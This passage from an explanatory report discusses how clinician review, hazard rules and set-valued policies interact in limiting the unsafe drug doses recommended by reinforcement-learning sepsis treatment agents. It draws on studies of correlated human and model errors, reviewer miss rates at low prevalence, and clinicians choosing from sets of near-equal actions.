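| Reach patients with review alone | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Reach patients if a limit removes the obvious ones | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Reach patients if a limit removes the subtle ones | 4 | 0 | 4 |

When a clinician reviews each recommendation, the hazard rate alone is a poor guide to what a limit adds. A limit that removes every obvious hazard lowers the hazard rate by 80% but prevents only 4 of the 17 hazardous doses that would otherwise reach patients. The other 13 still reach them, although simple multiplication would predict 20 × 0.17 = 3.4. A limit that removes the subtle hazards lowers the hazard rate by only 20% but prevents 13 of the 17 doses.

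*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. Some inputs are harder for both people and machines. The paper recommends that hospitals test a model and its clinicians on the same cases and count how often both are wrong. In its invented example, clinicians err in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. Both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, about twice the 0.71% expected if their errors were independent.

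Independence is also hard to demonstrate. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

Reviewers' miss rates can also rise as hazards become rarer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* found the same pattern among radiologists, who missed more cancers in routine breast screening, where cancer is rare, than in a test where it was common. A third of the recommendations in the simulated ward were unsafe,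 whereas 2% of the AI Clinician's recommendations were flagged.

This rise in reviewers' miss rate weakens the benefit of a limit without cancelling it. If a limit cut hazardous recommendations from 10% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 16% to 30% as it did in the laboratory, the share of recommendations that were both hazardous and missed would fall from 1.6% to 0.3%, a reduction of 81% instead of the 90% expected if the miss rate had not changed.

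### When the unusual dose is the better one

An agent can improve on doctors only by sometimes recommending what they would not have done. If the doctor reviewing its recommendations refuses every unfamiliar dose, patients get ordinary care, however good the agent is. Festor and colleagues call the difficulty a "mysterious oracle dilemma". The agent's advice may be better on average but bad in a particular case, and the doctor doesn't know whether this is such a case.

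Their experiment cannot resolve it. They designed the unsafe doses to look inappropriate to most clinicians, and specialists checked the scenarios, so the 83% measures how often physicians reject doses that most of their colleagues would also reject. The study had no patient outcomes, so nobody can tell whether the safe recommendations that physicians stopped were better or worse than the doses they preferred.

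A hazard rule built from clinical opinion, like the AI Clinician's, has the same gaps as a clinician's review. If experts had written such rules when doctors gave fluids first and vasopressors only later, they might have flagged early vasopressors as hazardous, and reviewers trained in the same practice would have agreed. If doctors wrongly think a dose is safe, both the rule and the reviewer will let it through.

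But doctors also make mistakes that they would recognise on reflection, and a written rule can help with these. For example, where clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated by oversight, a rule based on ordinary medical knowledge could have caught the mistake.

Restricting the agent to supported actions adds less protection when a clinician reviews each recommendation, because a cautious reviewer is likely to refuse doses that clinicians rarely give anyway. A limit learned from patients' outcomes, such as one based on medical dead-ends, could in principle catch hazards that clinicians don't know about, if its estimates were reliable.

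In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and Levin, 2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians used sepsis recommendations on real patient cases, and they often followed one part of the advice while rejecting or delaying another. This can turn a permitted recommendation into a hazardous treatment. For a patient with a blood pressure of 50 mmHg, an agent might recommend a low dose of vasopressor and almost no fluid, which no rule flags. If the doctor accepts the fluid level but delays the vasopressor, the low pressure goes untreated. To catch this, the system would have to check the doctor's final order as well as the agent's advice.

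### Offering several near-equal doses

If clinicians are going to adjust the advice anyway, the agent could show them which alternatives are nearly as good. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, developed an algorithm for this. A *set-valued policy* gives each state a set of actions, π(s), and the clinician picks one. The value of the policy assumes that the clinician always makes the worst choice in the set:

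V^π(s) = min Q^π(s, a), over the actions a in π(s)

The set contains every action that satisfies

Q^π(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) · V*(s)

where V*(s) is the best possible value and ζ is the share of it that the designer is willing to give up. Q^π already allows for poor choices from the set at later decisions. If the rule assumed perfect choices later, small losses could build up. With a reward only at the end, a 5% loss at each of 14 decisions would leave just 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, of the best value.

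In the invented example with the special indication recorded and ζ = 0.05, the threshold for patients without the indication is 0.95 × 82 = 77.9. Withholding the drug is worth 80, so the agent offers both withholding and the maximum dose. For patients with the indication, the threshold is 76 and withholding is worth 40, so the agent offers only the maximum dose. If doctors withhold the drug whenever they can, the task value is 80 and the hazard rate is 10%, both the same as with a penalty of 30.

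If the records omit the indication, the average value is 81.8 for the maximum dose and 76 for withholding it. A 5% margin allows only the maximum dose, but a 10% margin also allows withholding it, so a doctor who knows about the indication can choose correctly for each patient.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on 20,940 sepsis patients, with states and actions much like the AI Clinician's. With ζ = 0.05, half of the states had more than one recommended action, and healthier patients had more options on average. The best single-action policy had an estimated value of 91.6 with one off-policy estimator and 92.2 with another. The set-valued policy had values of 84.3 and 89.7, a loss of 8% and 3% respectively. These estimates assume a nearly random choice within the set, so they are a poor guide to how well a clinician would choose.

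The method's guarantees do not cover this use because they require rewards that are never negative and states that never recur, and the sepsis model meets neither condition. The rule also fails when the best action has a negative value, as it may for patients who are more likely to die than survive. If that value is −20, the threshold is −19, so even the best action falls below it. In such states the researchers used ordinary Q-learning updates instead.

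Some of the sets contained strange alternatives because the agent sometimes rated very high doses of both drugs as nearly equal to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that patients who receive such doses are so ill that their outcomes are similar with either option. A doctor who saw these options together might think they were equally safe. A hazard rule could use the patient's measured blood pressure to remove the dangerous options before the doctor sees the set.

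Tang and colleagues did not ask clinicians to use the sets. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea on 1,600 people playing a game about containing a wildfire. At each step, an agent narrowed the choice of burning squares to those it rated close to the best, and the player picked one to extinguish. With the best cutoff for "close", players scored about 30% better than people playing alone and 2.3% better than the agent alone. The researchers picked that cutoff from 45 options based on the same games, so luck may explain part of the small advantage over the agent.

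The players had to choose from the set they were given. The same restriction on a doctor would make review less useful, because a doctor who saw that every dose in the set was wrong for a patient could not refuse them all.
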